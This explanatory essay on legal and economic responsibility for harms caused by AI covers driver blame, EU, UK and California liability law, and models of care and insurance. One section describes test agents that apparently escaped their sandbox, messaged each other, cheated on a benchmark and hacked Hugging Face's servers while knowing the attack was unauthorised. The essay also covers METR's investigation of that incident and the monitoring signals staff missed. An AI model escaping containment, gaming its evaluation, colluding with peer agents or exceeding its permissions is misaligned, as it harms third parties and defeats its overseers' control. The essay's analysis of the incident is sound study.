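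Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

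Vasquez is an imperfect example because she had real control. She could have braked, and the board thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The care home's night nurse would fit the idea much better. But a person can deserve some blame and still receive too much. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had Vasquez do this for hours at a time, with no colleague beside her and little supervision. Porter and colleagues would say that a duty should be achievable with the support available, and Uber had removed some of Vasquez's support.

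McGee is an even weaker example. He bought his car and chose to use it, and the jury divided the responsibility between him and Tesla. If the jury had accepted Tesla's argument that he alone was to blame, he would have been closer to Vasquez's position.

The cases differ partly because civil and criminal courts assign responsibility differently. A civil jury can divide fault among the parties by percentage, while a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult when many people in a company each contributed a small part to a bad decision. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, so it faced some consequences, but nobody had to determine publicly how much of her death was the company's fault.

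### Agents that left their test

OpenAI's agents had no equivalent of a safety driver. In July 2026 the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it builds into its public products, because it wanted to learn what the models could do without them.

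OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of these tasks. Some had no solution, which their writers had not intended. Agents given such tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied software, then found a way to reach the internet and looked for help on other companies' systems.

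Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Some later attacked OpenAI's own research computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 secrets stored there.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. By then it had missed several chances to notice what was going on. The table follows OpenAI's account in its technical report.

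| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders who handled security incidents still did not understand what the board meant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
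| 5 July | After the internal service crashed, staff found that it had been under an intruder's control | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face the next day |

### What METR found

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

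OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had already worked out the answers using a forbidden method. They believed the scoring program would check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the answers they already had would have passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

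The agents' reasoning shows that they could describe what was wrong with the attack. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused until another agent posted a go-ahead signal with a six-minute deadline. METR concludes that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the results would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". This illustrates Lazar's distinction between recognising a reason and being disposed to act on it. It is less clear that the agents understood the reason, since a model trained on a great deal of human writing could produce such a sentence without treating the harm to Hugging Face as something that mattered.

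METR's researchers acknowledge several limits to their findings. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. They could not run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, though METR says that any important removal was noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Most importantly here, OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the safeguards were adequate or whether OpenAI had responded well. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it was not meant to establish whether anyone at OpenAI was at fault.

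### California's two claims

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two legal theories.

The first is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a safe road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number matters because nuisance law is better suited to a continuing danger than to a single accident. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face was one private victim and that OpenAI's safeguards have since been repaired. The court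 would then have to decide how much danger remains.

The second theory is deception, under the state's law on unfair business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure conditions and under close watch. Bonta alleges that this was misleading because the company broke its own internal policies and carried on when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This claim helps California avoid most of the difficulty about machines that act by themselves, because people at OpenAI wrote the assurances, regardless of who was responsible for the attack.

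Bonta is asking the judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also seeking financial penalties, according to Katz (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

The complaint rejects the popular idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

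OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If he is right, OpenAI has been much more open with METR than with the state, which is entitled to question it.

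They also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it told Hugging Face. This matters because a company that catches its own agents, even late, has some working oversight. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

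### When nobody gave the order

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says "no human directed" the attack. That seems to be true. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. American hacking law generally applies to people who break in on purpose. So a person who did what the agents did could go to prison, but it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI committed that crime. This comes close to a responsibility gap as Himmelreich defines it.

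The gap is narrow, however. Perhaps nobody is guilty of hacking Hugging Face, but people decided to train these models, switch off safeguards, give the agents a shared service and keep the test running. On Porter's view, the attack is attributable to those people even though they did not foresee it. They are in much the same position as the officer who sends out child soldiers he cannot control.

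OpenAI's role in training further weakens the excuse. The company found that one of the runs that produced the main model had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by forbidden means. Nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face, but the training had taught the model that such methods were rewarded. A manager who gives bonuses to salesmen who lie cannot defend himself by saying he never told them to lie to a particular customer.

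The people who ran the test could not have known that the agents would choose Hugging Face, or which weaknesses they would use, but the useful precautions did not depend on those details. Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, or kept it stopped after 5 July until they understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. It had switched some of these off to measure the models' full abilities. That is a legitimate purpose, but a monitor that only raises an alarm need not interfere with it.

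In OpenAI's defence, its staff responded to the July crash by closing the weakness they had found, withdrawing the agents' passwords and telling the maker of the internal service about the flaw. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, and courts are rightly wary of judging people by what they learned later. But the agents had already discovered one unknown flaw by themselves, and anyone who knew this on 7 July had good reason to expect them to look for another.

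No single person may have known enough. One team saw the message board in May, other staff traced the June alert, and the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not understand what the agents had been saying to each other. Each might have a fair excuse. List's account of companies as agents fits this situation well, because the failure to combine the three pieces of information was OpenAI's, even if it was not any one employee's.

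The on-call staff who advised against stopping the test in June had more control than the night nurse, and they made a decision that turned out badly. But they were answering an alert about a test whose purpose was to see agents attack software, and OpenAI had apparently not given them a rule that required them to stop it. If they took most of the blame, they would be a moral crumple zone for the company, as Vasquez was for Uber.

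Pusateri's point about other laboratories resembles the argument that Tesla's car met industry standards. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. This may show that the problem is hard to avoid, but it does not help OpenAI claim that it was unforeseeable. If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have been looking for it. OpenAI's claim is stronger if the others learned of the problem only afterwards, and Anthropic and Meta did disclose their cases in the weeks after the attack.

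The public may be more forgiving than this analysis suggests. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people blamed Henry much less when he gave a vague instruction and the AI chose to rob the bank. But Henry was only a customer, while OpenAI built and trained the models, wrote the instructions and ran the test. It was both the developer and the deployer, and no other company shared those roles.

If California wins, the civil penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to make its own claim for the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing its systems. If it sued for negligence, OpenAI would hold most of the evidence it needed. Lawmakers have since proposed bills that would specify in advance who is responsible for this kind of harm.

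## Laws that settle responsibility in advance

Some legislatures have tried to decide who answers for a machine before it harms anyone. In the European Union, the company that makes a defective AI system will have to pay for the injuries the system causes. In Britain, every self-driving car will need a company that is responsible for how it drives. California has a narrower law, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The US Congress has so far only considered proposals.

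### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. The rules cover products that reach the market from that date, and the 1985 directive still governs anything sold earlier. Suppose a care home in an EU country buys a new fall detector in 2027, and it misses a fall just as the old one did.

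Lawyers had been unsure whether software counted as a product, and the new definition of "product" includes it. The law's recitals, which guide courts without binding them, appear in an earlier printing of the same text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Under the recitals, software counts whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The resident would therefore have the same claim if the developer had sold only the software, which would not be true under Eric Goldman's rule.

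The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. A chatbot is software, but it usually does harm through its words, so European judges may have the same difficulty as the judge in *Garcia*, who tried to separate an app's design from the ideas in it.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If there is neither, they can sue the company that stored and shipped the product. Software that volunteers give away is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

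The care home is not on the list. It would count as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the detector, perhaps by retraining the model on its own recordings in a way that created a new risk. Otherwise the family would have to sue the home under national law, usually by proving fault, much as they would in the United States.

### The family's claim

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the people it is meant for and, if its whole purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so. The European Union gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a product. Like a smoke alarm, a fall detector exists to bring help before things get worse, even though it cannot prevent the initial accident. This favours the family, as does the fact that the detector is meant for people with walking frames. The developer could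 still reply that nobody is entitled to expect a detector that never misses.

A label giving the expected number of missed falls would not be enough to protect the developer because, according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The family could also get evidence more easily. Once they had shown that their claim was plausible, the court would have to order the developer to disclose relevant material, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. This material might include a list of the walking frames in the training recordings. The court could also make the developer present it in a form the family could understand.

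The court would have to presume that the detector was defective if the developer refused, if the detector broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it had obviously malfunctioned. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. One missed fall is probably not obvious enough to count.

Another presumption seems well suited to machine learning. It applies when a case is so technical that proving the defect, or its link to the harm, would be excessively difficult even with the developer's evidence. The family then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. This would spare them much of the difficulty they would face in an American court that expected their expert to design a better detector. But the developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example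 with a log showing that someone had unplugged the sensor.

If the court valued the harm from the delay at €100,000, the developer would owe all of it, even if the manager's failure to read the list of untested equipment had contributed. The developer could try to recover some of the money from the home. In the Florida example, a developer that was 40% responsible paid only 40%. The European Union also forbids contracts and national laws that limit what the injured person can claim, so a fund like the one Leibo and colleagues propose could not cap the developer's liability.

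### Control after the sale

Matthias thought that developers lose control of machines that keep learning. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can send updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software under its control or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

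Suppose the detector worked well for a year, and then the developer sent an update that was meant to reduce false alarms but made the detector miss falls beside unusual frames. The developer would be liable for the missed fall. If the developer had instead sent an update that fixed the fault, but the home had never installed it, the recitals suggest the developer would not be liable for the lack of an update. The family might then have to prove that the home was negligent.

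This is a weaker control than the philosophers have in mind. A company that can repair a model on Tuesday could not necessarily have prevented the fall on Monday night. But it could have spent the previous year looking for the fault, and nobody else could have repaired it.

### Faults that nobody could have found

The development risk defence is the closest to Matthias's argument. The developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. A trial with the resident's walking frame would probably have revealed the fault, so the defence would probably fail.

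The defence might succeed for a machine that learned a dangerous habit which no known test could have revealed. The victim would then bear the loss, as Matthias feared. But a judge would have to reconcile this with the recital on unexpected behaviour, which favours liability. Member states may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. Compensation for the same accident could therefore depend on the country where it happened.

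### Losing money is not enough

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also does not cover people who have only lost money, or whose complaint is only about privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that if they give their login details to an AI agent, they will have to bear any losses it causes. If an agent emptied a customer's account, the customer would have to rely on other laws, because the directive would not cover the loss. The same is true for people like Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot misled about a discount, and for anyone whose loan application a model unfairly rejects.

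Under the directive, only human beings can claim for their injuries, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July break-in.

### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in many cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did or failed to do. It covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it, so the family might have used it against the care home. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

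The argument resumed after the agent break-ins. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over it in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not even in force yet.

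Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, is among those who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's reply does not deal with compensation. The AI Act lets the Commission question and fine companies, but a fine does not pay the person who was hurt. Van Sparrentak's comparison isn't quite right either, because the new product directive already covers an AI system that injures someone the way a faulty charger might. Her stronger point is that a liability law should cover testing and development. Under the product directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service in the EU. A company that lost control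 of an unreleased model in a San Francisco laboratory could probably use this defence, even if the model injured someone in Paris.

### The person in the driving seat

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car to drive itself if it passes a self-driving test. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The authorisation must specify how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and where it works.

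Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for the way the car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that a register will identify this entity for every car, so people will be able to find out who is responsible before a crash happens. A licensed operator must also oversee any car that travels with nobody ready to take the controls.

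The UK Parliament has given the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car, the person who sits where they could drive while the car drives itself, immunity from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car is driven. If the car speeds through a red light, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. The immunity can continue after they take the wheel, provided they drive as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. It does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge may still be committing an offence.

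The Act is a direct legal remedy for the moral crumple zone. Porter's Jacinta, whose car prompted her to take over too late, would have been safe from prosecution in an authorised car. George McGee would not have been, because Tesla's Autopilot required him to watch the road. The Act establishes that difference before anyone gets in the car, so a company would find it harder to advertise a car as self-driving and then blame the driver for believing the claim.

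Immunity may also leave nobody to prosecute for the driving after a crash that would have been a crime for a human driver, which is close to what Danaher calls a retribution gap. The victim's compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 law. The car's insurer pays first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but none of this protected anyone then, because the section that defines the user-in-charge had not taken effect. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* points out that much of the detail about liability depends on regulations that ministers still have to make.

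### California bans an excuse

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant in a civil suit who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried this and lost. The bill's supporters wanted to rule out the argument by statute rather than wait decades for appeal courts to do so.

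The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for the bill's final stage, gives an invented example. A company saves money by not testing its driving software properly around construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. The company cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI decided to accelerate, but the pedestrian must still prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

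TechNet, a technology industry group, reasonably feared that the early draft of the bill would create strict liability by preventing companies from discussing what they could have foreseen. In September 2025, legislators added a passage that lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The amendment leaves half of the argument for a responsibility gap in place. A company can no longer argue that it is not liable because the machine made its own choice, but it can use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, OpenAI could defend itself by arguing that the attack was unforeseeable, but not merely by pointing out that no human directed it. Hugging Face would answer that OpenAI had seen several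 warning signs by early July.

AB 316 would change very little for the family in the care home. The developer could still argue that it had tested the detector with reasonable care, which is what it would have argued without the law. It would never have used the defense that the law bars, that the detector chose to ignore the resident.

### Drafts in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several liability measures in the autumn of 2026, but none has become law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including AB 316. Around the end of that month, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models,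 according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

On 7 October, Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents harm them. Third parties are people who never agreed to deal with the agent, such as Hugging Face's staff and customers.

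Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety requirements for the most advanced models, civil penalties for companies that break them, and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. States could adopt stronger protections. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

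The word "unintended" matters because American hacking law probably does not cover an attack that nobody at OpenAI intended. Under the draft, a developer could be liable even if nobody ordered the attack. But the sponsors are still writing the bill, and its effect will depend on whether a developer can avoid liability by proving it took reasonable care.

### Who is covered, and for what

| Law | Who is responsible | For which harms | What a defendant can still argue | Status in early December 2026 |
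|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product directive | The manufacturer, and an importer or similar company if the manufacturer is abroad | Injury to people, and damage to their private property or data | There was no defect, nobody could have discovered it, or the product was never on the market | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised self-driving entity, not the user-in-charge | Bad driving by an authorised car | Partly depends on future regulations | Passed in 2024, with full effect planned for late 2027 |
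| California's AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users, if existing law makes them liable | Any harm that supports a civil suit | Unforeseeability, lack of causation, or someone else's fault | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Harm to third parties | Not settled | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Unintended actions against third parties | Not settled | Outline |

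The European directive would help the care home's resident most, because it makes the developer liable even without fault and gives the family access to the developer's evidence, but it would not help Hugging Face. The two American drafts are aimed at cases like Hugging Face's, but the SAFE AI Act would not cover a simple fall detector. To protect both victims, a legislature would need to combine the two approaches or define the responsible party by what the machine does rather than by whether it is on sale or how advanced it is.

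Britain can name one company as responsible for each car because a car already needs the state's permission to use public roads. Nobody registers a chatbot or a fall detector in this way, and several companies may have adapted the same model before it reaches the user. The EU deals with this by making every manufacturer involved in a defect liable for the whole harm and leaving them to divide the cost afterwards. The injured person then has to find only one company that can pay.

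In Kiener's terms, these laws settle much more about who pays than about who answers. The family could receive the full €100,000 from the developer's insurer without anyone from the home explaining why it had ended the night rounds. They could learn something about the detector through disclosure of evidence, but only if they sued, and a settlement could end the case before they learned much.

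## What economic models say about incentives

Whoever has to pay when a resident is left on the floor overnight has a reason to prevent it from happening again. Economists who study liability are mainly interested in this incentive, and they compare legal rules by how much care each one leads a company to take before anyone gets hurt.

### How much care is enough?

The simplest model has three quantities. A developer spends *x* on care, perhaps on more testing, closer monitoring or a later release. The chance of harm, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. *L* is the size of the loss if the harm happens. The best level of care is the one that minimises the total expected cost:

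$$x + p(x)L$$

At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

$$-p'(x)L = 1$$

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that could do $1 billion of damage to strangers' computers. The developer can choose among three levels of care.

| Spending on care ($ million) | Chance of harm | Expected harm ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
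| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1 | 7 |

The highest level is best because it has the lowest total cost, though it still leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster. If spending another $4 million would only lower that chance to 0.05%, it would prevent $0.5 million of expected harm, so under the model it is best to stop at $6 million.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so its own costs are the totals in the table. It will spend $6 million on care even if it is indifferent to the strangers whose computers are at risk.

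### The Hand formula

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took too little care, so a court has to decide how much was enough. Judge Learned Hand, who had ruled on the tugs without radios in 1932, offered a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, and had sunk with its cargo of flour. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. The owner was negligent if

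$$B < PL$$

Economists apply the formula one step at a time, with *P* as the reduction in risk from each step. If the agent's developer could spend $3 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm, and another $3 million to prevent a further $4 million, it would be negligent to leave out either step. Likewise, if keeping one round at three in the morning would have cost the care home £6,000 a year and prevented £10,000 of expected harm from missed falls, the home was negligent to end it.

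A court may not know the probabilities. If the risk from the agent were a tenth as large at every level of care, the totals would be $1 million, $3.5 million and $6.1 million, and the best choice would be to spend nothing. For a new kind of agent, experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Under strict liability the court doesn't have to estimate the risk, because the developer makes its own estimate and pays if it is wrong.

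### Shavell's comparison

The standard comparison of the two rules is *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1980). He considers only how well each rule reduces losses from accidents. He assumes that people do not mind risk as such, that courts cost nothing to run, and that it does not matter who ends up richer or poorer.

If the court sets the standard at $6 million, a developer that meets it pays only for its care. Its costs at the three levels are $10 million, $8 million and $6 million, so it chooses the highest level of care, just as it would under strict liability. But the victims now bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm. Under Shavell's assumptions, it doesn't matter who bears that loss, but this is the main issue for anyone who thinks, as Kiener does, that a careful lorry driver still owes something to the parents of the child he killed.

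Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much of the activity they encourage. Suppose that releasing the agent is worth $6.5 million to the developer. Under negligence, the developer spends $6 million on care, keeps $500,000, and releases the agent, even though the release costs society $7 million in total, more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay the full $7 million, so it would not release the agent.

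A court could rule that the release itself was careless, but courts seldom make rulings of this kind. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of drivers, whom courts hold liable for speeding but not for driving more miles than their trips are worth. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, predicts in a post that courts will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

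Strict liability can also discourage releases that would benefit society. If the release is worth $6.5 million to the developer and another $5 million to people who never pay for it, its total benefit exceeds its $7 million cost. A developer that bears the full cost will still abandon it. Ramakrishnan, in an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers such external benefits in weighing strict liability for the makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build. This argument against strict liability is stronger for a fall detector, which protects people, than for an agent that mostly saves its users time, because users can pay for the time they save.

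American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, agrees that the activity should have to be dangerous but not that it should have to be uncommon. An activity does not become safer as it becomes more common, and the total harm it does usually increases. If courts keep requiring that the activity be uncommon, developers of AI agents could escape strict liability simply because their agents have become popular.

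Deployers' care matters too. If the care home knew that the developer would pay for every missed fall, the manager would have less reason to read the list of untested equipment. A court can correct this by reducing what the developer pays when the home was negligent, though the home must then be able to pay its share.

### Developers that cannot pay

The example so far assumes that the developer can pay $1,000 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies judgment-proof companies, whose assets and insurance are too small to cover the harm they may cause. If the agent's developer has only $400 million, it can lose no more than that, however large the harm. A 1% chance of losing $400 million costs it $4 million on average, which is less than the $6 million it would spend on proper care.

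The percentages that juries assign can have the same effect. For example, even a rich developer might expect to pay only 33% of the loss, the share of responsibility the jury assigned to Tesla.

| Who pays | Developer's cost with no care ($ million) | With $3 million of care | With $6 million of care | What it spends on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | 10 | 8 | 7 | $6 million |
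| Developer pays only if negligent | 10 | 8 | 6 | $6 million |
| Developer has assets of $400 million | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | Nothing |
| Developer pays a 33% share | 3.3 | 4.65 | 6.33 | Nothing |

If the developer expects to pay a fraction *f* of the harm, its costs are 10*f* with no care, 3 + 5*f* with some care and 6 + *f* with full care. It takes full care only if *f* is above three-quarters, and no care if *f* is below three-fifths. Its level of care changes only at these thresholds, so a developer that expects to pay 80% of the harm takes as much care as one that expects to pay for all of it, and one that expects to pay 55% takes none.

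The 33% row assumes that the developer's share stays the same however careless it is. A jury might well assign a larger share to a company that took no precautions at all. If everyone else took proper care, a careless developer could be the only party at fault and have to pay all the damages.

A company that is short of money sometimes takes more care under negligence than under strict liability. With assets of $700 million, the developer would choose the middle level of care under strict liability, because its costs would be $7 million at the lowest level, $6.5 million at the middle level and $6.7 million with full care. Under negligence, the cost of full care drops to $6 million, since meeting the standard frees the developer from all liability, so it takes full care. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds more care under negligence only if being careful takes effort rather than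 money. If it costs money, the paper finds more care under strict liability, because a company that can't pay in full has different odds of paying under each rule.

AI companies can run out of money. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) lists among the news of October 2026 a bankruptcy filing by Character Technologies, which settled with Megan Garcia over her son's death. The filing may have had little to do with lawsuits, but anyone harmed by the company's chatbots who has not yet been paid will now have to compete with its other creditors. Even a rich company can cause more damage than it can pay for. A developer worth a trillion dollars can pay only a tenth of the damages from a ten-trillion-dollar disaster, and nobody can collect anything after a disaster that kills everyone.

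### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to allow a company to carry out a dangerous activity only if it has enough assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that insurance improves care if the insurer can observe the care taken. Suppose the developer with $400 million must insure against the full loss, and the insurer bases the premium on the precautions it sees. The premium is $10 million with no care, $5 million with some and $1 million with the most. With the cost of care added, the totals are $10 million, $8 million and $7 million, so the developer now chooses the highest level of care.

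If the insurer cannot tell how careful the developer is, insurance can make the developer less careful. An uninsured developer with $800 million would face costs of $8 million with no care, $7 million with some care and $6.8 million with full care, so it would take full care. Once it has full insurance at a fixed premium, spending on care saves it nothing, so it stops being careful. The insurer expects this and charges $10 million, the cost of insuring a careless developer.

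A minimum asset requirement avoids this problem but shuts out companies that don't meet it. In the example, the developer needs more than $750 million in assets before it chooses full care. A smaller company might have an agent worth $20 million to its users. That agent would be worth releasing even with no care, but the requirement would keep it off the market.

Insurers would have to judge which training methods make an agent less likely to attack strangers. They have little data on past harm, and many seem reluctant to try. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policies to help a market for AI insurance develop. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for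 the most severe AI risks. This would at least give insurers estimates to debate, though those estimates could still differ by a factor of ten.

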